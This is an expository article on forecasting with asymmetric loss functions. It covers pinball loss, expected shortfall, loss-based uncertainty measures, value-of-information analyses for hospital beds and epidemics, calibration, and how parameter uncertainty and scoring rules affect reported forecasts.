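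A cautious vendor can also order less. Besbes and Rieger study a newsvendor who cares about profit and whose worst days have little demand. Minimising the expected shortfall of that vendor's losses multiplies the quantile level by 1 − β. For the earlier vendor with a selling price of €3, the level drops from 2/3 to about 0.07 at β = 0.9, so the vendor sells out on 14 days in 15. A vendor who minimises an average places the same order whether measuring profit or the cost of mismatched supply. Besbes and Rieger note that the orders can differ under expected shortfall, because the profit from meeting all demand varies from day to day.

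*Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) finds that even a profit-seeking vendor who doesn't know the full distribution of demand may order more when more risk-averse, if ordering is cheap.

### The price of using the wrong loss

For the hospital, wrongly using squared error raises expected loss by a larger factor than wrongly using LINEX. If LINEX with a = 0.1282 is correct, staffing for the mean gives 7.8 times the lowest possible expected loss. If squared error is correct, staffing for the LINEX forecast of 125.6 gives 2.6 times the lowest possible expected loss.

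Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, made a similar comparison with house prices. They used Zillow's estimates of the typical value of a three-bedroom home in each of New Jersey's 21 counties in April 2018. Their spatial model used neighbouring counties, migration, construction permits and household income to produce a distribution for each county. They took the viewpoint of a seller who loses more when a valuation is too low than when it is too high.

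From each distribution they calculated five forecasts: the mean, two LINEX forecasts with parameters of magnitude 0.6 and 1.1, and two power-divergence forecasts with λ = 22 and λ = 38. They then treated three loss functions in turn as the true one. The relative risk of a forecast is its expected loss above the minimum possible under the true function, divided by that minimum. A relative risk of 1 means the expected loss is twice the minimum.

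The study tabulates the interquartile range of relative risk, which is the width of the middle half of the 21 counties' values.

| Forecast used | True loss: squared error | True loss: LINEX 0.6 | True loss: power-divergence 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | best | 5.92 | 4,058 |
| LINEX 0.6 | 1.54 | best | 42.3 |
| LINEX 1.1 | 7.59 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Power-divergence 22 | 1.86 | 0.24 | 7.59 |
| Power-divergence 38 | 8.15 | 1.08 | best |

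These figures describe how much the penalty varies between counties, not its typical size, so 4,058 doesn't mean the mean was four thousand times worse in a typical county. Dixit and colleagues report, however, that the mean had a high relative risk under both asymmetric losses. The strength of the asymmetry mattered more than the loss family. The strong LINEX and strong power-divergence forecasts both corresponded on average to the 99th percentile of the county distributions, while the milder pair corresponded to about the 85th. The penalty for each strong forecast also varied fairly little between counties when the true loss came from the other family.

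Dixit and colleagues conclude that a flexible asymmetric loss can keep the risk low even when it differs from the true loss. Their table supports this only when the true loss is also asymmetric and of similar strength. They chose the parameters from a bend in a plot of past over- and underpredictions, not from what sellers lose on a bad valuation. The study therefore shows how much the formulas' results differ, but not how much money a seller would save by choosing the right formula.

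### Is choosing τ the same as choosing a degree of risk aversion?

Some economists use τ as a measure of risk aversion. Manski proposed in 1988 that a person might choose the option with the highest τ-quantile of their own payoff, rather than the highest average. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) contrasts this with expected utility, the standard theory, in which the shape of the utility function expresses the attitude to risk. In Manski's proposal that shape doesn't matter, because any increasing transformation leaves the ranking of quantiles unchanged, so only τ expresses an attitude to risk.

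In *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026) compare two gambles with the same τ-quantile, one of which is more spread out on both sides of it. A person who maximises a lower quantile prefers the narrower gamble, and one who maximises a higher quantile prefers the wider one, so a lower τ means more risk aversion. Using US data on consumption and several assets, they estimated τ at about 0.4, which they interpret as slight risk aversion. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) uses the same ranking.

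Manski's τ is a level in the distribution of the decision-maker's payoff, and the quantile at that level replaces the average as the criterion for choosing. The τ in pinball loss is instead a level in the distribution of demand, and the planner finds it by minimising an average cost. When the earlier newsvendor's selling price dropped to €1.25, the best τ fell from 2/3 to 0.2, although the vendor was risk-neutral throughout.

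Risk aversion can also change without affecting the forecast. Suppose a missing bed costs as much as an idle one and demand is normal with mean 100. The hospital staffs 100 beds whether it minimises expected cost or the expected shortfall of cost at any level β, so we can't infer from its choice how strongly its managers dislike bad weeks.

With unequal costs, an outside analyst can easily mistake risk aversion for a higher cost ratio. The 139.2 beds that minimise expected shortfall are the 0.975 quantile of normal demand, so an analyst who assumes pinball loss would infer a ratio of 39 instead of 9. Using that ratio, the analyst would correctly predict the hospital's choices for any normal distribution, but not if the shape changed. In the 25 scenarios, a risk-neutral planner with a ratio of 39 would staff 300 beds, and the planner minimising expected shortfall would staff 276.

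## How does the loss function change the measured amount of uncertainty?

For the hospital's 25 scenarios, the lowest expected loss was 2,160 under squared error and 10.2 under pinball loss at level 0.9. These figures have different units and scales, so comparing them means little. The choice of loss function can also change which of two forecasts is more uncertain and which data would reduce the uncertainty most.

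### Uncertainty as the lowest expected loss

Loss-based uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that a forecaster's own beliefs allow under a stated loss function. For a forecast distribution P and a loss ℓ(x, y), it is

H(P) = the minimum of E[ℓ(x, y)] over all possible reports x,

where the outcome y follows the distribution P. The forecaster uses the same beliefs to choose the best report and to work out its average loss.

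Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace this definition to Morris DeGroot (1962) and credit Philip Dawid (1998) with the two best-known examples, variance and entropy. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, calls the same quantity "generalized entropy".

Under squared error, the expected loss of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − mean)². The second term is zero when x is the mean, so the uncertainty is the variance.

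Under the log score, the forecaster reports a whole distribution. If they believe the probabilities p but report q, the expected score is −Σ p ln q. This is lowest when q = p, where it equals the entropy of the forecast distribution, −Σ p ln p. For the hospital's scenarios, the entropy is 1.27. For continuous outcomes, densities replace the probabilities, and the entropy can be negative.

A forecaster who knew the outcome in advance would have zero loss under squared error or pinball loss. H(P) is therefore also the expected reduction in loss from perfect information. If the loss is measured in money, H(P) is the most the forecaster should pay for that information.

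### Pinball loss and expected shortfall

Expected shortfall equals the mean plus 1/(1 − τ) times the lowest expected pinball loss, so the uncertainty at level τ is

lowest expected pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (expected shortfall − mean).

The uncertainty therefore depends on how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are, although the quantile does not. Raising the hospital's worst scenario from 300 patients to 3,000 would leave the best number of beds unchanged but raise the lowest expected loss from 10.2 to 107.4. A forecaster may know enough to recommend a number of beds and still have little idea how large the resulting loss will be. Xu shows that when a loss has an upper limit, small changes in the probabilities can change the uncertainty only slightly, but pinball loss has no upper limit.

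### Two regions whose order reverses

Suppose region A will have 60 or 140 cases next week, with equal probability. Region B will have 90 cases with probability 0.9 and 190 with probability 0.1. The expected number of cases is 100 in both regions.

| Loss function | Uncertainty in region A | Uncertainty in region B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (variance) | 1,600 | 900 |
| Log score (entropy) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
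| CRPS | 20 | 9 |
| Pinball, level 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pinball, level 0.9 | 4 | 9 |

Region A is more uncertain by every measure except the last. At level 0.9, the best forecast for A is 140 cases. This is never too low, so the only loss comes when 60 cases occur, and forecasts that are too high are penalised lightly. In region B, the best forecast is 90, which is 100 cases too low one week in ten. Raising it to 190 would make it 100 cases too high in the other nine weeks, for the same expected loss of 9.

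The order reverses at level 0.8, where both regions have an uncertainty of 8. If a health agency could buy a perfect forecast for only one region, it should choose B if its cost ratio is above 4 and A if below. The recommended numbers are a poor guide to this choice, because at level 0.9 the region with the lower number has more than twice the expected loss.

Variance also doesn't reflect the direction of the risk. A third region, the mirror image of region B, has 110 cases with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Its mean is again 100 and its variance 900, but its uncertainty at level 0.9 is only 1, because its rare outcome is a week with few cases.

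Such reversals occur only between distributions of different shapes. All normal distributions have the same shape, so each of these measures ranks them by standard deviation. But the measures grow at different rates as the standard deviation increases. Doubling it doubles the lowest expected pinball loss, quadruples the variance and adds 0.69 to the entropy.

### Comparing different quantile levels

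Comparing uncertainty at different levels can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. The table uses a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and three scalings of the same loss.

| Level | Cost ratio | Standard pinball loss | Overprediction costs 1 per unit | Underprediction costs 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.175 | 1.755 | 0.195 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.027 | 2.665 | 0.027 |

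With the standard pinball loss, a forecaster seems to become less uncertain as the penalty for underprediction rises relative to the penalty for overprediction. This happens because the two penalty rates always add up to 1. Moving from level 0.5 to level 0.99 cuts the penalty rate for overprediction from 0.5 to 0.01 but less than doubles the rate for underprediction. The forecaster can then guard against underprediction by forecasting high, which adds very little to the loss.

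If an idle bed always costs 1 and missing beds become more expensive, the lowest expected cost rises. It then equals the expected shortfall minus the mean. If a missing bed always costs 1 and idle beds become cheaper, the lowest expected cost falls.

Whether asymmetry increases uncertainty therefore depends on which penalty changed. Comparing two regions at the same level avoids this problem, because any rescaling multiplies both results by the same number.

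### Uncertainty in epidemic models

Steyn, Mills and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to epidemics in *A decision-theoretic framework for uncertainty quantification in epidemiological modelling*, first posted as a preprint in 2025. They say that epidemiologists define and classify uncertainty inconsistently. They instead measure it as the expected loss of the best estimate, given a model, the observed data and a loss function.

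The simplest example is a town of 10,000 people in which 10 of 100 randomly chosen residents test positive. Before the tests, every infection rate was equally plausible. Under squared error, the best estimate is 10.8% and the uncertainty is 0.00093, which corresponds to a typical error of about 300 people. Under absolute error, the best estimate is 10.5% and the expected error is about 240 people. Absolute error suits a planner with no special aversion to large errors.

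Their other example is the reproduction number R_t, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect under current conditions. Health authorities may consider it worse to underestimate R_t than to overestimate it. Steyn and colleagues suggest an asymmetric loss for this case, or a quantile loss to target tail risk. In the preprint, they gave the motive as being "conservative about epidemic control".

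The published version calls such authorities "risk averse", although a planner who minimises expected pinball loss is risk-neutral about the size of a shortage. The connection with tail risk is sound, because the lowest expected pinball loss depends on the expected shortfall. But Steyn and colleagues use squared error in their application, so the suggestion remains untested for R_t.

Steyn and colleagues divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, based on the data that someone could realistically collect. The irreducible part is the expected loss that would remain with those data, and the reducible part is the rest. In the town, a perfect test of all 10,000 residents would reveal the infection rate, so all the uncertainty is reducible, but if the test were imperfect, some would remain even after everyone was tested.

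R_t, by contrast, would remain uncertain even if every infection were on record, because chance affects how many people each case infects and the epidemic happens only once. In the model, all of this remaining uncertainty is irreducible. If some infections go unreported, finding them would reduce the uncertainty about R_t.

Bickford Smith and colleagues define irreducible uncertainty as what would remain after unlimited data. They recommend giving the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty little weight in practice, because nobody has unlimited data, and instead estimating the benefit of a finite amount of data. Steyn and colleagues follow this advice. Uncertainty that is "irreducible" with one type of data may then still shrink with another.

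A forecaster should expect new data not to raise uncertainty on average, provided that the predictions of those data are coherent with the model. Coherence means that both come from one joint set of probabilities, so averaging the updated beliefs over all possible new data returns the current beliefs. A particular set of new data can still raise uncertainty, for instance by contradicting the old data.

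The proof works for any loss function. After seeing the new data, the forecaster could keep the old estimate. By coherence, the average loss from doing so equals the current lowest expected loss. Choosing the best estimate for each possible result gives an average loss that is no higher.

Coherence fails, for example, if an epidemiologist suspects that untested residents differ from volunteers and widens the predictions for the untested residents without changing the model that estimates the infection rate. More testing may then raise expected uncertainty. Standard Bayesian models are automatically coherent. The preprint includes the stronger claim that only Bayesian models are coherent, but the published version omits it.

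Steyn and colleagues also state, in their supplement, that the expected reduction is zero only if the data carry no information about the target. This is too strong. Suppose a region has calm weeks, with 90 or 110 cases, and volatile weeks, with 60 or 140, all four equally likely. Learning which type of week is coming changes the forecast distribution, but the mean is 100 either way, so the expected squared error stays at 850. The expected pinball loss at level 0.5 doesn't change either. At level 0.9, the lowest expected loss falls from 4 to 2.5, because the forecaster can lower the forecast from 140 to 110 in calm weeks.

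Steyn and colleagues then asked how much wastewater testing reduces uncertainty about R_t for COVID-19. They used an existing model fitted to New Zealand data from January and February 2023. Laboratories tested wastewater on 41 of about 60 days, and the daily samples covered between 31,000 and 3.6 million of the country's 5.15 million people.

In the first comparison, adding the wastewater data to the model reduced the variance of R_t by an average of 16.9%. The largest daily reduction was 54.4%, but on some days the variance rose by up to 12.6%.

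To estimate the benefit of testing the whole population's wastewater every day, the researchers simulated the missing measurements from the fitted model, refitted it, and repeated this 100 times. On average, the variance fell by a further 14.6%, making it 29.4% lower than with reported cases alone. They treat this as a plausible limit on what wastewater testing can achieve.

These percentages would be smaller under pinball loss. If R_t is roughly normally distributed, the lowest expected pinball loss at every quantile level is proportional to the standard deviation, and a 29.4% fall in variance is only a 16% fall in standard deviation. The health authority would need a loss function measured in money to decide whether either reduction justifies the laboratory costs.

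All these results also assume that the model is correct, as Steyn and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the hospital planner from the earlier example, who applies a cost ratio of 9, thinks the standard deviation of demand is 10 when it is really 20. The planner expects an average cost of 17.5, in units of the cost of one idle bed. The actual average cost is 44.4, while a planner with the right distribution would have an average cost of 35.1. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn against confusing these three quantities. The 17.5 measures the planner's uncertainty, and a low value is no evidence that the forecast is good. The 44.4 measures the planner's performance, and the 35.1 measures the variability of demand itself.

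### What new data are worth

Suppose the hospital can get only one of two sources of information before choosing the number of beds. A laboratory test would show only whether the 300-patient scenario is coming. A count of early admissions would show whether demand will be 60, 90, or at least 120, but not how far above 120 it will go. The table shows the expected loss that would remain with each source.

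| Loss function | Now | After the laboratory test | After the admissions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2,160 | 526.5 | 1,111.5 |
| Log score | 1.27 | 1.11 | 0.24 |
| Pinball, level 0.5 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Pinball, level 0.9 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

Under pinball loss, the count is worth nearly twice as much as the laboratory test at level 0.5, but the test is worth more at level 0.9. With the earlier costs of €900 per missing bed and €100 per idle bed, the test saves an average of €6,480 and the count saves €5,280. Under the log score, the count is worth much more than the test because it separates the common scenarios, and the distance between scenarios doesn't affect the score.

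The count can also raise uncertainty. If it shows that demand will be at least 120, the lowest expected loss at level 0.9 rises from 10.2 to 15.4, because the hospital would then staff 300 beds and usually leave 180 of them idle. The other two possible results determine demand exactly, so the average uncertainty across all three still falls.

Economists call this kind of calculation value-of-information analysis. In *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, the mathematician D. Feldman calls one experiment at least as informative as another, under a given measure of uncertainty, if it leaves no more expected uncertainty whatever the initial beliefs. Each measure produces its own partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of experiments unranked.

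Eze, Geard and colleagues (2023), in *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, applied the method to intensive-care beds at the start of COVID-19. Their example urban settlement, in the Asia-Pacific islands, had 450,000 people and nine intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients. Managers could buy 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 more. They did not know how severe cases would be, how infectious children were compared with adults, or the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune.

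Each of these parameters could be low, medium or high, giving 27 scenarios. The number of extra beds needed in each, calculated with an epidemic model, ranged from 0 to 1,584. Each missing bed added 1 to the loss. Each surplus bed added γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, because beds reserved for COVID-19 are unavailable to other patients. The loss from a missing bed is therefore 1/γ times the loss from a surplus bed.

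When all scenarios were equally likely, perfect information about the scenario was worth nothing at γ = 0 and the equivalent of 65 missing beds at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0, surplus beds carry no penalty, so managers should buy 200 whatever they learn. Because 15 of the 27 scenarios require no extra beds, their best choice at γ = 0.8 without further information is to buy none, but they would regret this in a severe outbreak.

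Despite the zero at γ = 0, the managers may not know what is coming. Even with 200 extra beds, the average shortage across the scenarios is 238, and the cap on purchases prevents them from reducing it further. When choices are limited in this way, the lowest expected loss includes harm that no information could prevent, but the value of perfect information excludes that harm.

Eze and colleagues found that severity was the most valuable parameter to learn, followed by R₀, and that learning the infectiousness of children had no value. The last result comes partly from their method. For each parameter, they averaged the number of beds needed over the other two parameters before choosing how many to buy. The averages for low, medium and high infectiousness of children are 221, 310 and 385 beds. All three exceed the cap, so the best number to buy appears to be the same in each case.

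Averaging the losses instead gives the usual value of information for each parameter. The next table shows these values in missing beds, calculated from the shortfalls that Eze and colleagues list, with all 27 scenarios treated as equally likely.

| Information | γ = 0.1 (cost ratio 10) | γ = 0.8 (cost ratio 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| All three parameters | 13 | 65 |
| Case severity | 8 | 42 |
| R₀ | 0 | 12 |
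| Infectiousness of children | 0 | 5 |

The ranking at γ = 0.8 is the same as theirs, but learning how infectious children are now has some value. With the stronger asymmetry, learning R₀ no longer has any value, because managers should buy 200 beds whether it is low, medium or high.

The unit also determines whether the total value of information rises or falls with the cost ratio. As the ratio rises, the total falls from 65 to 13 when measured in missing beds, but rises from 81 to 129 when measured in surplus beds. The value of information about R₀ is zero in any unit.

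Caution about shortages also affects these results twice. For each scenario, Eze and colleagues used the 95th percentile of simulated peak shortages, then applied a cost function that usually penalizes shortages more. A cleaner calculation would apply the unequal costs to the full set of simulations.

### Matching the measure to the task

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) tested how much harm a mismatched measure does in practice, using models that assign probabilities to a list of categories. They compared measures based on the log score, the Brier score and zero-one loss. The Brier score is the squared difference between each category's forecast probability and its outcome (1 for the correct category, 0 for the others), added up over the categories. Zero-one loss is 1 if the category that the model considers most likely is wrong,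 and 0 otherwise.

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer when it is too uncertain. Hofman and colleagues proved that the best policy is to decline the cases with the highest expected loss, measured with the same loss used to score the remaining answers. In an experiment on a standard dataset of forest types, the uncertainty measure based on the scoring loss did best for each of the three losses, most clearly for zero-one loss. With only two categories, all three measures rank the cases identically.

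The same reasoning applies when the agency scores a forecaster by pinball loss at level 0.9 and the forecaster may hand one of the two regions to a better-informed colleague. The forecaster should hand over B, but ranking the regions by variance would lead them to hand over A.

Two further experiments used only parameter uncertainty, which machine-learning researchers often call epistemic uncertainty. One trained a network on a set of photographs and used its uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images from other sets. The log-score measure did best in all nine comparisons with this training set. In one comparison, it gave an unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a familiar one 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the Brier measure and 76% for the zero-one measure.

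In the other experiment, models chose which images a person should label next. The zero-one measure led to the fewest classification errors. Hofman and colleagues suggest this is because it ignores images that all plausible versions of the model put in the same category, even if they give that category different probabilities.

The proof for selective prediction is the strongest support for matching. The labelling experiment is consistent with matching, since zero-one loss was also the final score. The task with unfamiliar images has no comparable loss to match, so the log score's success there is only an empirical finding. None of the experiments used pinball loss or any other loss that treats high and low numerical errors differently.

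### Should uncertainty depend on anyone's costs?

If idle beds became half as expensive, the hospital's lowest expected cost under normal demand would fall from 35.1 to 20.4. Nobody would have learned anything about influenza, so it seems strange to say that uncertainty had fallen by 42%.

In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed an alternative, a measure of the information in an experiment based on Claude Shannon's work on entropy. He intended it for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A scientist who publishes an estimate of R_t can't know every future reader's loss function, and readers may disagree about what it should be. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that decision-makers with different losses may need different measures, and that the right loss can be hard to specify.

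Entropy does not depend on the harm a forecast error would cause, but it also ignores how far apart the possible outcomes are. A region that will have 99 or 101 cases with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, the same as region A, which will have 60 or 140. For a hospital, the first region is almost perfectly predictable. Variance would reflect this difference, but it is based on squared error, which treats an unexpected surge and an unexpected lull alike.

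The objection is a good reason to keep the forecast distribution separate from the expected cost of acting on it, but it doesn't settle what a forecaster should publish. It is a weaker reason to ignore costs when deciding which data to buy, because the data are bought to improve a decision. An agency comparing uncertainty from one month to the next should hold the loss function fixed. Otherwise, a change in prices will look like a change in how much the agency knows.

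The agency may not need to know exactly how much worse underprediction is than overprediction. It can calculate each region's lowest expected pinball loss at every quantile level and see where the ranking of regions changes. For regions A and B, it only has to decide whether underpredicting by one case is more than four times as bad as overpredicting by one.

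## Should a forecaster shade the forecast towards caution or report the whole distribution?

A forecaster should normally report the whole distribution and let each user apply their own loss function. Shading the forecast, which means moving it towards the less harmful mistake, makes it less useful to anyone who weighs the mistakes differently. If there is room for only one number, the forecaster can report a quantile and state its level. Either way, the distribution should include the forecaster's doubts about the model, because those doubts are part of what the forecaster believes.

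### One distribution, several users

Suppose the hospital's forecaster believes that next week's demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and four people use the forecast.

| User | Cost ratio | Best number |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist stocking a drug that takes weeks to reorder | 19 | 132.9 |
| Bed planner | 9 | 125.6 |
| Accountant predicting income | 1 | 100 |
| Manager who can cheaply hire extra nurses at short notice | 0.25 | 83.2 |

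If the forecaster publishes only the bed planner's 125.6, the nursing manager who relies on it faces an expected cost nearly four times the lowest possible. For that manager, a cautious forecast is a lower one. A forecaster may also shade the forecast for private reasons. One who gets blamed for shortages but never for idle beds has their own cost ratio, which may not match anyone else's in the hospital.

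With the full distribution, all four can find their own number. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes the general idea as separating prediction from decision-making, so that one forecast can serve many loss functions and stays useful when a loss function changes.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives this idea a mathematical basis for repeated forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as rain. Each user takes the action that would be best if the forecast probability were right. A user's regret is the utility they lose compared with acting on the event's long-run frequency every time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that optimising forecasts for a single score, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee that every user's average regret shrinks to zero. Calibrated forecasts guarantee this whatever the users' costs, provided their utilities are bounded.

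The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a forecaster who reports the long-run frequency every day also meets it. When there are more than two possible outcomes, calibrating each outcome's probability separately does not protect every user.

A calibrated forecaster can also withhold information. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies forecasters who choose, among calibrated forecasts, those that best serve their own aims. In the earlier example, a region has 90 or 110 cases in calm weeks and 60 or 140 in volatile weeks. A forecaster who knows which type of week is coming, but always reports the four values as equally likely, is perfectly calibrated. A health agency planning at level 0.9 would then prepare for 140 cases even in calm weeks. An honest forecaster should therefore report everything they know, as well as adding no safety margin.

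### When there is room for only one number

Gneiting insists that anyone who asks for a single number must say in advance which score they will use or which summary of the distribution they want. He calls this instruction a "directive", a term he takes from the meteorologists Murphy and Daan. He also quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complained that surveys ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some respondents may then report their mean, others their median, and others a quantile that reflects their own loss function.

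Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price shows how much it matters to tell forecasters how they will be scored, because the same beliefs can lead to very different reports. On a day when the true mean is 1, a fully informed forecaster should report 1 under squared error and 0.455 under absolute error. The best report is 2.366 if the score is the size of the miss divided by the forecast, and as close to zero as the rules permit if the miss is divided by the outcome instead.

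If the hospital's forecaster reports 125.6 to suit the bed planner and an auditor then scores it by squared error, the expected score is 1,057, compared with 400 for reporting the mean. Gneiting would let entrants in forecasting competitions submit a separate number for each summary the organisers plan to score.

A labelled quantile is useful because users can act on it and check it. If a forecast gives 125.6 beds as the 0.9 quantile, that many beds should be enough in nine weeks out of ten. After a year, the hospital can check this by counting the weeks in which they were not enough, which it could not do if the forecast gave the number without the label.

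A second labelled number helps a lot. If demand is normal, a median of 100 and a 0.9 quantile of 125.6 imply a standard deviation of 20, so the pharmacist can work out that the 0.95 quantile is 132.9. But this calculation can be far off if the assumed shape is wrong. In the hospital's original 25 scenarios, the median is 90 and the 0.9 quantile is 120. A normal distribution fitted to these values puts the 0.97 quantile at 134 patients, when it is actually 300. Users who care about the far tail therefore need the forecast to include those quantiles directly.

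A forecaster who works for a single planner, and knows that planner's costs, may reasonably also recommend how many beds to provide. That is advice on a decision, so the forecaster should state the cost ratio behind it.

### Adding the margin twice

Suppose the forecaster sends the bed planner 125.6 and calls it "the forecast". The planner takes this to be the expected demand and adds the usual margin of 25.6 beds, so the hospital staffs 151.

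With 151 beds, the hospital runs short in about one week in 190, although one week in ten would be optimal given its costs. Having 151 beds would be justified only if being one bed short cost about 190 times as much as having one bed idle. The table gives the expected cost as a multiple of the cost of one idle bed.

| What the hospital does | Beds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds a margin | 100 | 79.8 |
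| One person adds it | 125.6 | 35.1 |
| Forecaster and planner both add it | 151.3 | 51.6 |
| A ward manager adds it again | 176.9 | 76.9 |

Adding the margin twice raises the expected cost by 47%, or about €1,650 a week if an idle bed costs €100. If a third person adds it too, the expected cost is almost as high as if nobody had.

The opposite mistake causes the hospital a larger loss, 44.7 units a week instead of 16.5. A planner who has seen shaded forecasts before may assume that an unshaded forecast of 100 already includes a margin, and staff only 100 beds. If the forecaster writes "mean" or "0.9 quantile" beside the number, the planner doesn't have to guess which it is.

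### Parameter uncertainty belongs in the report

So far the forecaster has known the mean of demand exactly, but in practice they estimate it. Suppose demand still varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 20, but the forecaster's beliefs about the mean follow a normal distribution centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15, which is roughly what they could learn from two comparable past weeks.

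Demand can then differ from 100 because the week is unusual or the estimate of the mean is wrong. If the two errors are independent, their variances add: 20² + 15² = 25². The forecaster's distribution for next week's demand is normal with a standard deviation of 25, not 20.

| Level | Quantile ignoring doubt about the mean | Quantile including it | Chance that demand exceeds the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
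| 0.90 | 125.6 | 132.0 | 15.3% |
| 0.95 | 132.9 | 141.1 | 9.4% |
| 0.99 | 146.5 | 158.2 | 3.1% |

If a forecaster reports 133 as the 0.95 quantile, that number covers demand only about 91% of the time. The mismatch gets worse further into the tail, and at level 0.99 shortages are three times as frequent as they should be.

Including this doubt widens the distribution rather than shading it towards caution. It raises the upper quantiles, but it also lowers the lower ones, with the 0.05 quantile falling from 67 to 59, and it leaves the median at 100. A forecaster should include the doubt even without knowing what a bed costs.

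Staffing 125.6 beds instead of 132 raises the bed planner's expected cost by only 4%, from 43.9 to 45.5. The bigger error is in the budget, because the planner expects a cost of 35.1 rather than 45.5. Reporting the 20 and the 15 separately also helps, since more data on past weeks would shrink only the 15.

Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, worked out the effect exactly for several distributions. Their main example is an insurer that must hold enough capital to cover its losses with probability p, but the same calculation applies to flood defences or a stock of antiviral drugs. If losses follow an exponential distribution and the insurer estimates their mean from n past losses, the true probability of failure is

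[1 + (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − p))]^(−n).

European rules require a failure probability of at most 0.5% a year. The formula gives 0.65% with 50 past losses and 1.4% with 10, nearly three times the limit.

Even if the insurer's estimate of the mean is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given amount, the effects on the failure probability do not cancel. If the estimate is 20% too high, the failure probability drops from 0.5% to 0.17%. If it is 20% too low, the probability rises to 1.44%. The average of those two probabilities is 0.81%, which is higher than the original 0.5%.

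Gerrard and Tsanakas compare two remedies. The insurer can keep the estimated distribution and use a stricter quantile level, which with 10 past losses means about 0.9991 instead of 0.995. Or it can keep the level and use a predictive distribution, which is wider because it averages over the plausible values of the unknown mean. For the exponential distribution, both remedies lead to the same capital, about 32% more than the uncorrected figure. Gerrard and Tsanakas recommend the predictive distribution, because regulators would otherwise need a different level for every portfolio. It also lets the insurer or regulator choose the level based on the cost of failure alone. With a stricter level, a reader could not tell how much of the margin was due to the cost of failure and how much to scarce data.

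Weather and climate forecasts can understate the risk of extremes when they treat fitted parameters as exact. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, simulated this common practice by fitting an extreme-value distribution to 50 yearly maxima. Levels that should have been exceeded once in 200 years were exceeded more than once in 100. They also describe a government with 1,000 flood defences, each designed to have a 1% chance of failing each year. If the engineers ignored parameter uncertainty, the government should expect more than 10 failures a year, and its repair budget will be too small.

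Averaging over the parameters requires a prior, a distribution of plausible parameter values before seeing the data. Jewson and colleagues choose priors that make the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. The theory supplies such a prior for 10 of their 12 models. It does not supply one for the full extreme-value distribution, where their best method greatly reduces the error but does not remove it. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, explain that a prior with the right coverage at one quantile level often has the wrong coverage at another. They propose a prior that minimises a weighted average of the squared errors over all levels, and users who care most about extremes can give extreme levels more weight.

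The choice of prior can affect forecasts of large values. In a study of ocean storms, *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) found that ignoring parameter uncertainty made the distributions too concentrated, so large values came up more often than predicted. Including that uncertainty worked much better, but one standard prior still underpredicted large values more than another did.

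Machine-learning models rarely come with an exact formula for parameter uncertainty. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance variation in the outcome and the uncertainty about the model separately, then adds them with adjustable weights. It scales the intervals to cover the required share of held-out outcomes, and chooses the ratio of the weights that gives the lowest pinball loss. On 17 datasets, its intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two methods that each used only one of the components, with coverage at the required level. So including both kinds of uncertainty doesn't necessarily give a forecaster wider intervals than scaling up one kind to reach the same coverage.

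### How proper scores penalise the wrong spread

A proper scoring rule should remove the incentive to shade the forecast. But real forecasts are never exactly right, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score. Buchweitz and colleagues show that many proper scores penalise a forecast that is too wide differently from one that is too narrow by the same factor.

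Suppose demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Two forecasters get the mean right, but one reports a standard deviation of 40 and the other reports 10. The table shows how far each forecaster's expected score is above the best possible one.

| Score | Reported standard deviation 40 | Reported standard deviation 10 | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.32 | 0.81 | Too narrow |
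| Dawid–Sebastiani | 0.64 | 1.61 | Too narrow |
| Quadratic | 0.0033 | 0.0066 | Too narrow |
| Spherical | 0.013 | 0.013 | Neither |
| CRPS | 1.83 | 0.92 | Too wide |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean and variance. The quadratic and spherical scores both reward a high density at the outcome, but they correct differently for how concentrated the forecast is overall. The energy score, which generalises the CRPS to several dimensions, penalises excess spread more heavily.

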